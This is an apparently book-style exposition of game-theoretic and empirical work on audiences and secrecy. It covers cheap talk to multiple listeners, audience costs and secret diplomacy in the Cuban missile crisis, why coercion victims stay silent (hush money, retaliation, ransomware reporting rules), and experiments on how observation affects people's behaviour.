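*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two states is true and two listeners who do not. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the true state. The speaker's words are cheap talk, so they matter only if they change what the listeners do. The table gives made-up figures for two speakers. Each figure is what the speaker gains by telling the truth instead of lying, assuming the listener believes what the speaker says.

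| Speaker | True state | First listener alone | Second listener alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, speaking to its bank and its union | Profits are high | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| | Profits are low | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Minister, speaking to a foreign envoy and to voters | He can compromise | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| | He cannot compromise | +1 | +2 | +3 |

A listener can believe the speaker only if the speaker is better off telling the truth in both states. The chain would lie to the bank when profits are low and to the union when they are high, so neither believes it in private. In public, a lie that gains the chain 2 from one listener loses it 3 from the other, so it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

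The minister is in the opposite position. He and the envoy both benefit if she knows whether a compromise is possible, so he tells her the truth in private. In public he would claim that he cannot compromise even when he can, because voters dislike compromise, so the envoy would learn nothing. The voters' presence makes his message lose the credibility it had in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They suggest that public treaty negotiations might be only posturing for this reason. If the envoy mattered more to the minister, so that each +1 became +4, he would benefit from telling the truth in public too, and the voters could also believe him.

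If the speaker would be honest with each listener alone, he will also be honest with both together, since he gains from honesty with each. This holds only if he would tell each of them everything he knows, and when there are more than two states, he may be willing to reveal only part of the truth. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) presents cases with three possible types of speaker in which listeners can learn something in private but nothing in public.

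A speaker may also prefer to say nothing. In one of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a boss knows which of two candidates will get a promotion and wants both to stay with the firm. If each will stay as long as she thinks her chance is at least 40%, both will stay while they think it is 50%. An honest announcement would lead the losing candidate to leave. A state that could defend only one of two allies would have a similar reason not to say which one it would defend.

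*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students. In the first part, a sender who knew whether the state was heads or tails sent a message to one receiver. In the second part, the sender had to send the same message to two receivers, whose payoffs came from games in the first part. An uninformative message would be true half the time.

| Predicted effect of the second receiver | True messages in private, to each receiver | True messages in public | Receivers who followed the public message |
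|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the sender is honest with both | 97% and 96% | 100% | 98% and 97% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 95% and 92% |
| One receiver disciplines talk with the other | 96% and 72% | 92% | 97% and 17% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 22% and 69% |
| None, because the sender is honest with neither | 72% and 63% | 56% | 55% and 70% |

Senders changed their behaviour in the predicted direction in every comparison. Receivers found it harder to work out what the other receiver's presence meant. In the third game, the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's followed the message only 17% of the time, although it was true 92% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think this receiver considered its own conflict with the sender but ignored the other receiver. Such mistakes became rarer with experience, but governments in a crisis rarely have twenty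 rounds in which to learn.

### Public outline, private detail

A speaker can combine public and private talk. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, study a speaker who knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number is next season's demand, and the chain wants each of two suppliers to prepare exactly that amount. Each supplier would like to prepare that amount plus its own bias.

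The chain talks to each supplier in private as if the other did not exist, but in public it talks as if to a single supplier with the average of the two biases. If the biases are −½ and +½, neither supplier can believe anything the chain says in private, but the average is 0, so the chain can announce the exact figure in public. If they are 0 and +½, the chain can tell the first supplier everything in private, but the average of ¼ is just large enough to make public talk useless. Private talk therefore suits a speaker whose listeners are far from its own position on average, while public talk suits one whose listeners disagree sharply with each other but are close to its position on average.

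When the biases are 0 and +¼, the chain does better by combining public and private talk than by using either alone. It first announces publicly whether demand is above or below 0.732. If demand is above, it then privately tells the first supplier the exact amount. If demand is below, it says nothing more. Its average loss, measured by the squared gaps between what it wants and what the suppliers prepare, is 0.129, compared with 0.135 in the best purely public equilibrium and 0.146 in the best purely private one.

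The improvement over public talk is small, but it shows how a public statement stops the chain from telling the first supplier the truth about high demand while telling the second that demand is low. The chain's silence when demand is low also matters, even though the first supplier wants exactly what the chain wants. If the chain always told that supplier the exact figure privately, its public announcement would matter only to the second supplier, who would have no reason to believe it.

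### Threats that voters hear

A government that is willing to fight over territory wants its adversary to know this, but a bluffing government will also claim to be willing. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that a domestic audience can make the threat believable. A leader who makes a public threat and backs down incurs an audience cost, because voters may conclude that he is incompetent or has damaged the country's credibility. This is separate from the loss of the territory, which he would suffer even if he had never made a threat.

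In Fearon's model, two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost grows as the public confrontation continues. The condition for conceding is easiest to see at a single moment. Let V be the value of the prize, W the leader's net cost of war, a the audience cost so far, and p the chance that the opponent will fight rather than yield. Standing firm is worth (1−p)V − pW on average, and backing down is worth −a. The leader therefore concedes only if

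a < pW − (1−p)V.

With V = 10, W = 12 and p = 0.8, the right side is 7.6, so a leader backs down if his audience cost is 5 but stands firm if it is 8. If he becomes certain that the opponent will fight, the right side rises to 12. Once a passes 12, he prefers war to retreat whatever the opponent does. If both leaders' audience costs pass 12 before either learns how determined the other is, they go to war.

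Audience costs also discourage bluffing. Suppose that a leader who would never fight thinks the opponent has a 60% chance of yielding to a threat. Bluffing then has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 and an expected loss of 0.4 × a, so it is worthwhile only if a is below 15. An opponent has reason to take a threat seriously if the leader would lose 20 by retreating, but not if he would lose nothing. Fearon therefore expected democracies to do well in crises, since their voters can remove a leader. Unlike an incumbent firm, which fights to impress future entrants, Fearon's leader fights because his own side has already heard him promise to.

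An ally that hears a statement can also make it credible. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, considers a state that promises to help a smaller protégé in a dispute. The protégé may take a harder line because of the promise. A state that did not intend to help would not want to encourage this, so the promise can give the adversary some evidence of the state's intent, even though making it requires no sacrifice.

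### Threats that only the target hears

Much crisis diplomacy is private, even though leaders should always threaten in public if audience costs are what make threats credible. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) explains this by assuming that the target of a threat has an audience too. A target who yields in public looks weak to his own voters, so publicity makes a threat more believable but also harder to yield to.

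A simplified version of the game has three steps. The challenger makes a threat, either in public or in private. The target yields or resists. If it resists, the challenger either attacks or backs down. If the threat was public, the challenger incurs an audience cost for backing down and the target's leader incurs one for yielding. Neither incurs this cost if the threat was private.

Suppose the target loses 4 if it gives up the disputed territory, 10 if there is a war, and nothing if the challenger backs down. It yields to a private threat if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%. If the humiliation of yielding in public adds 5 to its loss, it yields to a public threat only if it thinks that chance is above 90%. A challenger loses nothing by bluffing in private, so challengers who would not fight also make private threats, and the target learns nothing from hearing one. Assume that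 audience costs are high enough to stop all public bluffs.

| Challengers who would really fight | Humiliation of yielding in public | Response to a private threat | Response to a public threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Yields | Yields |
| 50% | 7 | Yields | Resists, and war follows |
| 30% | 5 | Resists | Yields |

In the first row, a threat that the target half believes gets the same result as one it knows to be true. Secrecy is efficient because the challenger gets the territory either way and the target's leader avoids humiliation. In the second row, the target would lose 11 by yielding in public, more than it would lose in a war, so only a private threat can avoid a fight. In the third row, the target has too little reason to fear an attack, so the challenger has to make its threat public to be believed. Secrecy therefore works when the target already thinks war is fairly likely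 and would lose a lot by yielding in public.

The target also needs a way to hide or explain what it gives up, which is difficult when the concession is land. Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the Alaska-Canada border dispute. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt privately warned the British government that he would impose the American line if an arbitration tribunal failed to settle it. The British member of the tribunal then voted with the three Americans. Britain could present the result as a legal judgement, although the two Canadian members refused to sign it.

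Private threats may also be more credible than the simplified game suggests. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) credits Anne Sartori with the explanation that states need to maintain a reputation in bargaining. If an adversary catches a state bluffing, the state will have more trouble convincing that adversary next time, even if no voter hears about the bluff.

### The missiles in Turkey

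The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 depended on a concession that the American government hid from most of its audiences. The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on television. On 27 October Nikita Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange. Kennedy's government already regarded these fifteen Jupiter missiles as obsolete.

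Kennedy told his advisers that most people would think it fair to trade the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that America's allies would see it as selling out Turkey to protect the United States. That evening Kennedy met eight of his advisers and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States would publicly promise only not to invade Cuba. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin privately that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, but that this could not be part of any public agreement. He also warned that time was running out. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles, and the Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

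| Audience | What it knew about the promise |
|---|---|
| Kennedy and the eight advisers | Everything, from the start |
| Khrushchev and the Soviet leadership | Received it from Dobrynin by 28 October |
| Vice President Lyndon Johnson, the head of the CIA and several other advisers | Not told |
| Congress | Heard from senior officials in 1963 that there had been no deal |
| Turkey and the other NATO allies | Heard that submarines carrying newer missiles would replace the Jupiters |
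| Fidel Castro | Found out in 1963, apparently through a slip by Khrushchev |
| The public | Learned of it in stages between 1969 and 1989 |

Kennedy's secret promise during the Cuban missile crisis to remove American missiles from Turkey is an example of reputation segmentation by a government. Allies and most other observers thought he had refused to bargain over an ally's defence and had won, while Khrushchev knew that he would trade to avoid war. Khrushchev could not reveal what he had received in return for withdrawing his own missiles, and much of the harm from the secrecy fell on him. Chinese leaders accused him of capitulating, and Cuba was among the complaints his colleagues drew up before removing him in 1964.

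Kurizaki's argument fits only half of this case. Secrecy protected Kennedy, who had made the public threats, but Khrushchev backed down publicly. How much Kennedy needed the secrecy is also unclear. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the head of the United Nations to propose the same trade publicly if the private offer failed. Kennedy may therefore have been willing to accept the embarrassment rather than go to war.

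Nobody can measure what concealment did for America's standing, because nobody knows how allies would have reacted to an open trade. They might have forgiven the removal of fifteen obsolete missiles when a better replacement was on its way. Bundy later acknowledged one clear harm. He wrote that by keeping the promise secret, he and the others had misled their colleagues, successors and allies into thinking that standing firm had been enough. Those misled included Johnson, who became president a year after the crisis.

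### What makes a secret promise credible

Khrushchev relied on the promise even though he had no document and no witnesses he could call on. When he tried to put it in writing, Robert Kennedy returned the letter. According to Dobrynin's report, Kennedy explained that such a letter might surface one day and ruin his political career.

That danger is also a reason to believe a secret promise. In 2013 Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that leaders who secretly reassure an adversary take a real risk, because the adversary could reveal the reassurance. Suppose breaking a promise would raise a leader's payoff by 4, exposure would lower it by 30, and an angry partner has a 20% chance of exposing him and being believed. The expected loss from exposure is 6, which exceeds the gain of 4, so he keeps the promise. If the chance were only 10%, the expected loss would be 3 and he would break it. The leak probability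 q therefore has to be high enough for the partner to trust the promise and low enough for the leader to risk making it.

The United States had leverage too. According to Bundy, the advisers wanted Dobrynin to understand that any public Soviet reference to the promise would cancel it. This gave Khrushchev a reason to keep quiet until the Jupiters were gone.

Most secrets also have a small audience at home, the officials who have to carry out a private promise. They may resign, leak the promise or turn against a leader who breaks it. Leaders who don't face elections may fear this elite audience most. But each additional person who knows makes exposure more likely. If each of the nine Americans at the evening meeting had a 2% chance per year of revealing the promise, there would have been about a 30% chance of it coming out before the presidential election two years later.

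Secrecy can also cause trouble after the two sides have agreed. According to an event report from Tufts University, secret early talks can make agreement possible on subjects that are otherwise taboo. But if the secrecy lasts too long, people at home may feel blindsided by the deal and refuse to ratify it. Either side may also leak true or false information to disrupt the negotiations.

### Do voters punish empty threats?

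Michael Tomz tested Fearon's central assumption in a survey experiment published in 2007. He told more than a thousand American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The outcome was the same in both, but about 16 percentage points more people disapproved of the president who had made the threat. Disapproval was greater when the president had escalated further before backing down. Respondents who explained their disapproval tended to mention the president's inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence.

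Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that this happens much outside surveys. They point out that a survey makes the broken threat obvious, whereas news coverage may not. They looked for the mechanism in crises after 1945 and found hardly any sign of it, and no case in which a public that had opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

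Their main explanation is that leaders avoid committing themselves. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that added to a government's existing commitments. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" and left loopholes. Even after a clear threat, a leader can say that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet fighter aircraft it had warned about were not on their way. In another survey experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty for backing down was much smaller when the president could point to new information.

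Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about the policy than about whether the leader kept his word. In 1898, during a confrontation with France over Fashoda, on the Nile, the British public was already furious and wanted a hard line when the government published its uncompromising letters to France. Publishing them seemed to commit the government to that line, but the prime minister would have suffered politically for yielding even without the letters. In the inequality above, that political damage is part of the loss from giving up the prize, not an increase in a.

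Finally, an authoritarian target may not understand the mechanism. People tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to attribute its actions to its character rather than pressure from voters. The Princeton students made a similar mistake when they ignored what the sender had at stake with the other receiver.

Kenneth Schultz had already offered an explanation for the lack of historical cases. If audience costs are high, leaders will not make threats that they might have to abandon, so historians will rarely see a leader punished for backing down. Snyder and Borghard answer that this argument is too strong, because a threat with no risk of punishment has no special credibility, and leaders do sometimes back down. Schultz's argument still implies that finding few punished leaders is weak evidence against the theory.

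Another way around the problem is to infer audience costs from the pattern of disputes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* does this for pairs of countries and estimates that when both countries' costs rise equally, 80% of pairs become more peaceful in the long run. States seem to avoid starting disputes with opponents who would face high audience costs for backing down. These estimates depend on the model, however, and the costs themselves remain unobserved. A country's type of government is an important predictor of the estimated costs, but not the only one. Leaders of a country with a rival state, for example, seem to face lower costs for backing down.

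### Public and private signals compared

Theories about secret diplomacy are even harder to test. Gill and Spirling point out that researchers don't know which topics governments discuss privately and which publicly. One solution is to ask people to judge hypothetical crises, as *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* did with 1,203 American citizens. Both public and private threats made participants think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect.

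Researchers can also wait for the archives to open. In 2019 Katagiri and Min used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union repeatedly demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin. They used statistical learning methods to compare public Soviet statements, private Soviet messages and actions such as troop movements with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Actions changed those assessments most. Private messages had more effect than public statements, which were noisier.

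Noise in Khrushchev's public threats is a plausible explanation. He announced a six-month deadline in November 1958, let it pass, and made similar demands in 1961. Officials who read his speeches had to separate real warnings from propaganda meant for other listeners, as in Farrell and Gibbons's case of subversion. A message delivered to one ambassador was easier to interpret than a speech.

The Berlin documents are a weaker test of Fearon's theory. The speaker was a Soviet leader who faced no voters, so his public threats may have carried small audience costs. Governments may also reserve private messages for what they mean most seriously. The survey respondents, who had no history of speeches to sort through, found public threats slightly more convincing than private ones.

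## Why victims of coercion keep quiet

Khrushchev kept Kennedy's promise secret because revealing it would have cancelled it. The jam producer has no such bargain with the supermarket chain, but it may well keep quiet about the squeeze, which keeps the leak probability q low. The chain can often count on this silence because a victim who reports bears most of the burden while other people get most of the benefit.

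### The costs and benefits of reporting

Let B be what the victim itself gains by reporting, such as the chance of a refund. On the other side, the extortionist may retaliate, with probability r, and cause a loss of R. Other extortionists may learn that this victim gives in, which costs it S. Embarrassment or legal trouble may cost it E, and it gives up any payment for silence, H. It reports only if

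B > rR + S + E + H.

Suppose a complaint is worth 2 to the jam producer. Complaining carries a 30% chance that the chain drops the producer, a loss of 10, so this risk costs it 3 on average. Other buyers might demand the same discount, which would cost it 1, and the bank might cut the producer's credit on hearing that its main customer underpays, which would cost it another 1. Reporting costs 5 in all, more than the complaint is worth, so the producer keeps quiet even though nobody has paid it to. A warning might save 20 other suppliers 1 each, but the inequality does not include their total gain of 20. They could afford to compensate the producer for reporting, but they don't know it has anything to report.

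Some victims complain anyway, because they are angry or have little left to lose. If 30% of complaints reach the chain's other partners, q is 0.3 times the share of victims who complain. In the earlier illustration with 21 partners, coercing one of them was profitable only if q was below about 0.061. About one victim in five must therefore complain to deter coercion. If only one in ten does, q is 0.03 and coercion is profitable.

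### Hush money

The chain can also pay the producer to keep quiet. In the same illustration, losing the other 20 partners would cost the chain 180, so a complaint with a 30% chance of reaching them costs it 54 on average. If free legal help raised the producer's B from 2 to 6, reporting would leave the producer better off by 1, but it would do better still by accepting any payment above 1 to stay silent.

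Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Hush money*, model this trade in lawsuits. A company has harmed one person who knows it and perhaps a second who blames bad luck. If the first victim's case goes to trial, the second is certain to learn of the company's involvement, even if the company wins. The chance is lower after an open settlement, say 50%, and lower still after a sealed one, say 20%. If a second lawsuit would cost the company 100, sealing the settlement saves it 30 on average, and the first victim can demand a share of that. The second victim unknowingly bears the loss, since they would have received most of the 100.

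Only the company knows whether a second victim exists. The first victim can therefore offer it a choice between a sealed settlement at a higher price and an open settlement at a lower price, and a company that expects another lawsuit will choose the sealed one. In 1988 Xerox paid two families about $4.75 million and relocated them after they blamed a chemical leak for illnesses that included a rare cancer. The judge sealed the records and forbade the families to discuss the case.

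In this model, the first victim gains from the option of secrecy and the second loses. The average victim may gain and the average company may lose, because secrecy lets the first victim charge more. That result assumes the company's guilt in one case reveals nothing about its guilt in the other. *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) instead assumes the company is equally culpable in both cases, as it would be if it had treated everyone alike. The average victim then loses from secrecy and the average company gains. This second model better fits a central player that coerces all its dependent suppliers in the same way.

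Conoco had settled with 178 residents of two North Carolina trailer parks over petrol in their drinking water when a clerk mistakenly gave a reporter the sealed agreement. A court imposed a civil penalty on the reporter and the newspaper for the leak, based on the extra cost to Conoco of future lawsuits. The company already faced more than fifty. An appeal court later reversed the contempt findings on procedural grounds. Nobody knows how common such settlements are, because when a lawsuit ends in a private agreement to keep quiet, courts record it only as a voluntary dismissal.

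### Retaliation

The eBay rating system left unusually clear evidence of retaliation. Buyers and sellers could rate each other, and each rating appeared immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a problematic rating (negative, neutral or later withdrawn), the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers typically took less than a day to answer a negative rating with a negative one, compared with about three days to give a negative rating after receiving a positive one.

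The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and only 0.35 when the buyer did. This suggests that sellers were responding to the buyer's rating, not only to a bad sale that left both sides unhappy. Buyers seem to have understood the risk of retaliation, since in more than 70% of cases where only the buyer left a problematic rating, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first. Bolton and colleagues add that later buyers could see a seller's past retaliation, which may have discouraged them from complaining.

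In spring 2007 eBay added detailed ratings that only buyers could give, so sellers could not respond with the same kind of rating. In 2008 it moved to a system in which only sellers are rated on their conduct. Wolitzky notes that the reason was probably concern about retaliation. The change removed the retaliation term, rR, for buyers.

A regulator usually cannot take away the chain's power to threaten so easily. If it inspects the chain only after a complaint, the chain can threaten to stop doing business with the producer after any inspection. The producer stays silent, no inspector comes, and the chain never has to carry out its threat. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows that a regulator who responds closely to complaints gives the offender the information needed to target such threats. To keep receiving complaints, the regulator has to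 make its actions less reliable evidence of who complained.

Suppose an inspection costs the chain 10 and dropping the producer costs it 9. The regulator inspects 35% of cases without a complaint and 60% of cases with one. Silencing the producer then lowers the chance of an inspection by 25 percentage points, which saves the chain 2.5. But the chain must also drop silent producers whenever an inspector comes, which costs it 3.15 on average, so the threat is no longer worthwhile. If the regulator instead inspected after every complaint, silence would save the chain 6.5 and the threat would be worthwhile again. To protect the producer, the regulator must therefore ignore some true complaints and make some pointless visits.

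The same idea works in surveys. Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues asked workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by their managers. For some workers, they recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded "yes" could not prove that the worker had complained. Because they knew the share, they could subtract the false answers from the total. Reported sexual harassment rose from about 2% of workers to between 6% and 7%.

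### When a complaint becomes a threat

Making complaints more powerful also makes false ones more valuable. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) models a long-lived principal who deals with a series of agents. Each agent chooses how hard to work, the principal chooses what to pay, and the agent then sends a message that all later agents see. If agents report honestly, the principal pays those who work because they would otherwise report the principal. But an agent can also shirk and threaten to report the principal unless it pays.

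Suppose good jam costs the producer 3 to make and a complaint costs the chain 5. A producer that delivers good jam and is paid 5 earns 2, but it can earn 4.90 by delivering worthless jam, which costs it nothing, and threatening to complain unless it gets 4.90. The chain pays because a complaint would cost it more. No producer therefore makes good jam. The chain then has no valuable trade to lose, so complaints can no longer hurt it and it pays nothing. Barron and Guo prove that every equilibrium of their basic model has zero effort and zero pay, however patient the principal is.

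The remedy is to give more power to complaints from agents who worked. If complaints count only when a test finds the jam good, and the test is right 90% of the time, a producer of good jam can demand 4.5 and keep 1.5 after costs. A producer of bad jam can extort only 0.5. Checking what the chain paid usually does not help, because it does not show whether the producer had earned the payment. The chain must also be unable to tamper with the test, since it would like to fake evidence of bad jam to discredit a true complaint.

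A continuing relationship can also help sustain effort, because the producer can later reward the chain for refusing to pay for bad work. In the model, this supports effort that costs an agent up to three times what each side would lose if their later dealings went badly. A relationship worth 0.5 to each side could therefore support effort costing 1.5, but good jam requires more effort than that.

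Barron and Guo do not expect everyone to behave this way, but some people do. A 2019 investigation found Airbnb hosts who switched guests to different accommodation at the last minute and wrote scathing reviews of any who asked for a refund. When only buyers leave ratings, they can coerce sellers instead. Etsy, an online marketplace, has to forbid buyers from threatening sellers with negative reviews to get refunds.

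### Extortionists who want publicity

The supermarket chain needs its victims to keep quiet because it has willing partners to lose. A ransomware gang, which locks or steals an organisation's data and demands money, has hardly any willing partners among its victims. It wants future victims to know that it carries out its threats and keeps its word when victims pay. Many gangs publish data from victims who refuse to pay, but not from those who pay. The loss side of the coercion inequality is close to zero for such a gang, so a higher q does little to deter it. Public news of a payment may even help the gang by showing that hospitals or schools are worth attacking. But a report to the police can hurt it, because they may trace the money or recover the means of unlocking the data.

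Most ransomware victims seem not to report the attack, although nobody has a reliable count of unreported payments. In January 2023 the FBI said only about 20% of the Hive gang's victims had reported to law enforcement. Its agents had spent months inside Hive's network, so it could compare the gang's records with its own. In Britain, a government survey estimated in 2025 that ransomware had hit about 19,000 businesses in a year. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* gives a figure of just over 300 voluntary reports in the past year. The survey estimate is rough and the periods differ, but these problems could not plausibly account for such a large gap.

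The company Chainalysis estimates ransom payments from cryptocurrency records, so its totals don't depend on victims coming forward. According to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), Chainalysis found that ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025 and that fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. These figures don't show how many of those who paid told the authorities.

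Kidnap insurance relies on a more selective silence, which keeps information from kidnappers but not from other insurers. Insurers generally forbid customers to reveal that they have a policy, because kidnappers who knew would seek them out and demand more. This keeps S low. But the political economist Anja Shortland found that insurers share information among themselves and employ specialists who bargain slowly, so that one family's large payment does not raise the ransom for the next.

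### What the remedies change

A duty to report adds a penalty for silence to the right-hand side's competitor, B. If a firm that hides a payment has a 20% chance of facing a fine of 20, reporting is worth 4 more to it than before. For the jam producer, whose costs exceeded its benefit by 3, that would be enough. The main rules on ransomware differ in what they require and how far they have got:

| | Reporting duty | Ban on paying | Status |
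|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Larger businesses must report a ransom payment | None | In force since May 2025 |
| Britain | Medium and large firms must report an attack within 72 hours of discovery, and any payment | Public sector and critical infrastructure | Announced on 3 December 2026, not yet law |
| United States (federal) | Critical infrastructure operators must report an attack within 72 hours and a payment within 24 | None | Passed in 2022, but the duty starts only with a final rule |

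The Australian rule comes from the Cyber Security Act 2024, which IDM's *UK prepares for Ransomware Payment Ban* calls the first mandatory framework of its kind. The American agency in charge proposed its rule in 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. The US states of North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransoms since 2022, according to IT-Administrator's *UK*.

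The British deadlines come from CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. In July 2025 the UK government also backed a scheme requiring businesses outside the ban to notify it before paying a ransom. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* points out that the December announcement did not mention this requirement. The announcement also gave no timetable or means of enforcement.

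All three duties send reports to the government, which helps in fighting gangs. They would do little against the supermarket chain unless the government published what it learned. A ban on paying would instead reduce what the extortionist can gain. But it would also raise E for a hospital that pays anyway, because the hospital would then have a crime to hide. Participants in a 2025 workshop at the defence think tank RUSI doubted that a British ban would deter many attackers, since most attackers choose targets opportunistically and British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total.

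Limits on non-disclosure agreements reduce H. Since 2022, California has barred settlements that stop employees who have filed a claim from describing workplace harassment or discrimination, although the settlement amount can stay secret. The federal Speak Out Act of December 2022 covers only sexual harassment and assault, and only agreements signed before the dispute arose. Neither law would help a supplier in a commercial dispute.

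Such limits protect later victims, but the first victim can no longer be paid for silence. Daughety and Reinganum (2003), in *Secrecy and Safety*, find a wider benefit, since firms that settle confidentially make less safe products on average than firms committed to openness. Their lawsuit models assume that the first victim always sues. In practice, some victims may hire a lawyer only because they hope for hush money, so a ban on secrecy could leave a few cases undiscovered.

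In 2012, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed an information escrow, which addresses victims' fear of being the only one to complain. It holds each complaint in confidence until another one names the same party. Suppose a producer who complains alone gains 2 and loses 5, while two complaints together are more believable and harder to punish, so each producer gains 6 and loses 4. Depositing a complaint is then worthwhile however small the chance of a match, because nothing happens without one. An escrow also makes false accusations harder in Barron and Guo's model, because the accuser would need an accomplice.

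An escrow that waits for a second complaint cannot catch a party with a single victim. If the chain squeezes five suppliers and each has an even chance of depositing a complaint, a match occurs 81% of the time, but if it squeezes one, a match never occurs. Offenders may respond by choosing fewer victims. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) study courts that add up accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one offence, and severe punishment gives offenders a reason to limit the number of victims. A true victim then expects nobody else to come forward and hesitates to risk retaliation, so accusations carry little information and offences remain frequent. An escrow reduces that risk for a lone victim, and a match need not lead straight to punishment. Callisto, which matches victims of sexual assault at American universities,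 puts them in touch with a counsellor who explains their legal options and lets them decide what to do next.

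## How people behave when observed and unobserved

In the models so far, the supermarket chain treats a supplier well only if mistreating it would cost the chain something later. Real people may also behave decently when nobody will find out, or respond to a witness who can do nothing to them. Suppose the chain's accounts office has a poster of staring eyes on the wall and a trainee who sees every payment but deals with no suppliers and reports to nobody. The bakeries also find out whether the chain pays on time, and they can sell elsewhere. Only the bakeries enter the incentive constraint, since only they can impose a future loss. Experimenters have studied all three situations, and people often group the results together as the effect of "being watched".

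### Pictures of eyes

Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money with a recipient who has no say. In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler put two stylised eye shapes on the desktop background of some players' computers, and those players gave more. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts hung pictures of either eyes or flowers, in alternation, above the honesty box in a university tea room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, eyes that looked straight at the viewer worked best.

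Pictures of eyes can't report what people do, but they may still affect behavior. The usual explanation is that people evolved to react to signs of a watcher as if their reputation were at stake, even when they know nobody is watching. Several field studies seemed to confirm this. In *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good*, people spent about twice as long clearing away rubbish when images of eyes were nearby.

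Other researchers could not find the effect. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes one failure with online donors and lists others in games played in total darkness or after long exposure to images of eyes. In 2017, Stephanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, and found no overall effect of eye images on generosity. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) also found no effect in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*.

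Defenders of the effect reply that it depends on whether people notice the eyes and whether being watched would matter in that setting. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* also cites a later meta-analysis that found eye images reliably reduce antisocial behaviour. Both findings could be true, since Northover's team studied giving and the later meta-analysis studied misconduct, such as dropping litter. Misconduct is closer to what the chain does to the jam producer. But if the effect wears off with exposure, the poster will do little for a producer whose invoices are processed under it every month.

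### Witnesses and audiences

Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with about 788,000 participants in all. They found an average correlation of 0.141 between being observable and helping others. If half of the people in a study were observable and about half of everyone helped, that would correspond to 57% of the observable people helping and 43% of the rest. The average conceals large differences between settings:

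| Setting | Correlation | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cue only, no real observer | 0.10 | 49 |
| Other participants observe | 0.15 | 45 |
| Experimenter observes | 0.20 | 12 |
| Onlooker with no part in the study observes | 0.35 | 12 |
| Choice cannot affect how others respond | 0.12 | 110 |
| Choice can affect how others respond | 0.25 | 24 |
| Single decision | 0.11 | 94 |
| Repeated decisions | 0.27 | 25 |
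| Field or online | 0.08 | 35 |
| Laboratory | 0.17 | 99 |

As reputation models would suggest, observation mattered more when others could respond and when people made repeated decisions. Onlookers had the largest effect of any observers, which is harder to explain because they could not reward or punish anyone within the experiment. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the scrutiny was unusually intense. In one study, the onlookers stood directly behind the participants. Participants may also have worried about meeting the onlookers again outside the laboratory.

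This result rests on only 12 effects, and when Bradley and colleagues tested the significant factors together, only the difference between single and repeated decisions clearly remained. A later experiment, *Green when seen?*, found no evidence that real observation affected choices about environmental conservation. The trainee in the accounts office might therefore restrain the chain's managers considerably or not at all. The results vary so much that, if the true effects are normally distributed, being observable would make people less helpful in about a fifth of settings.

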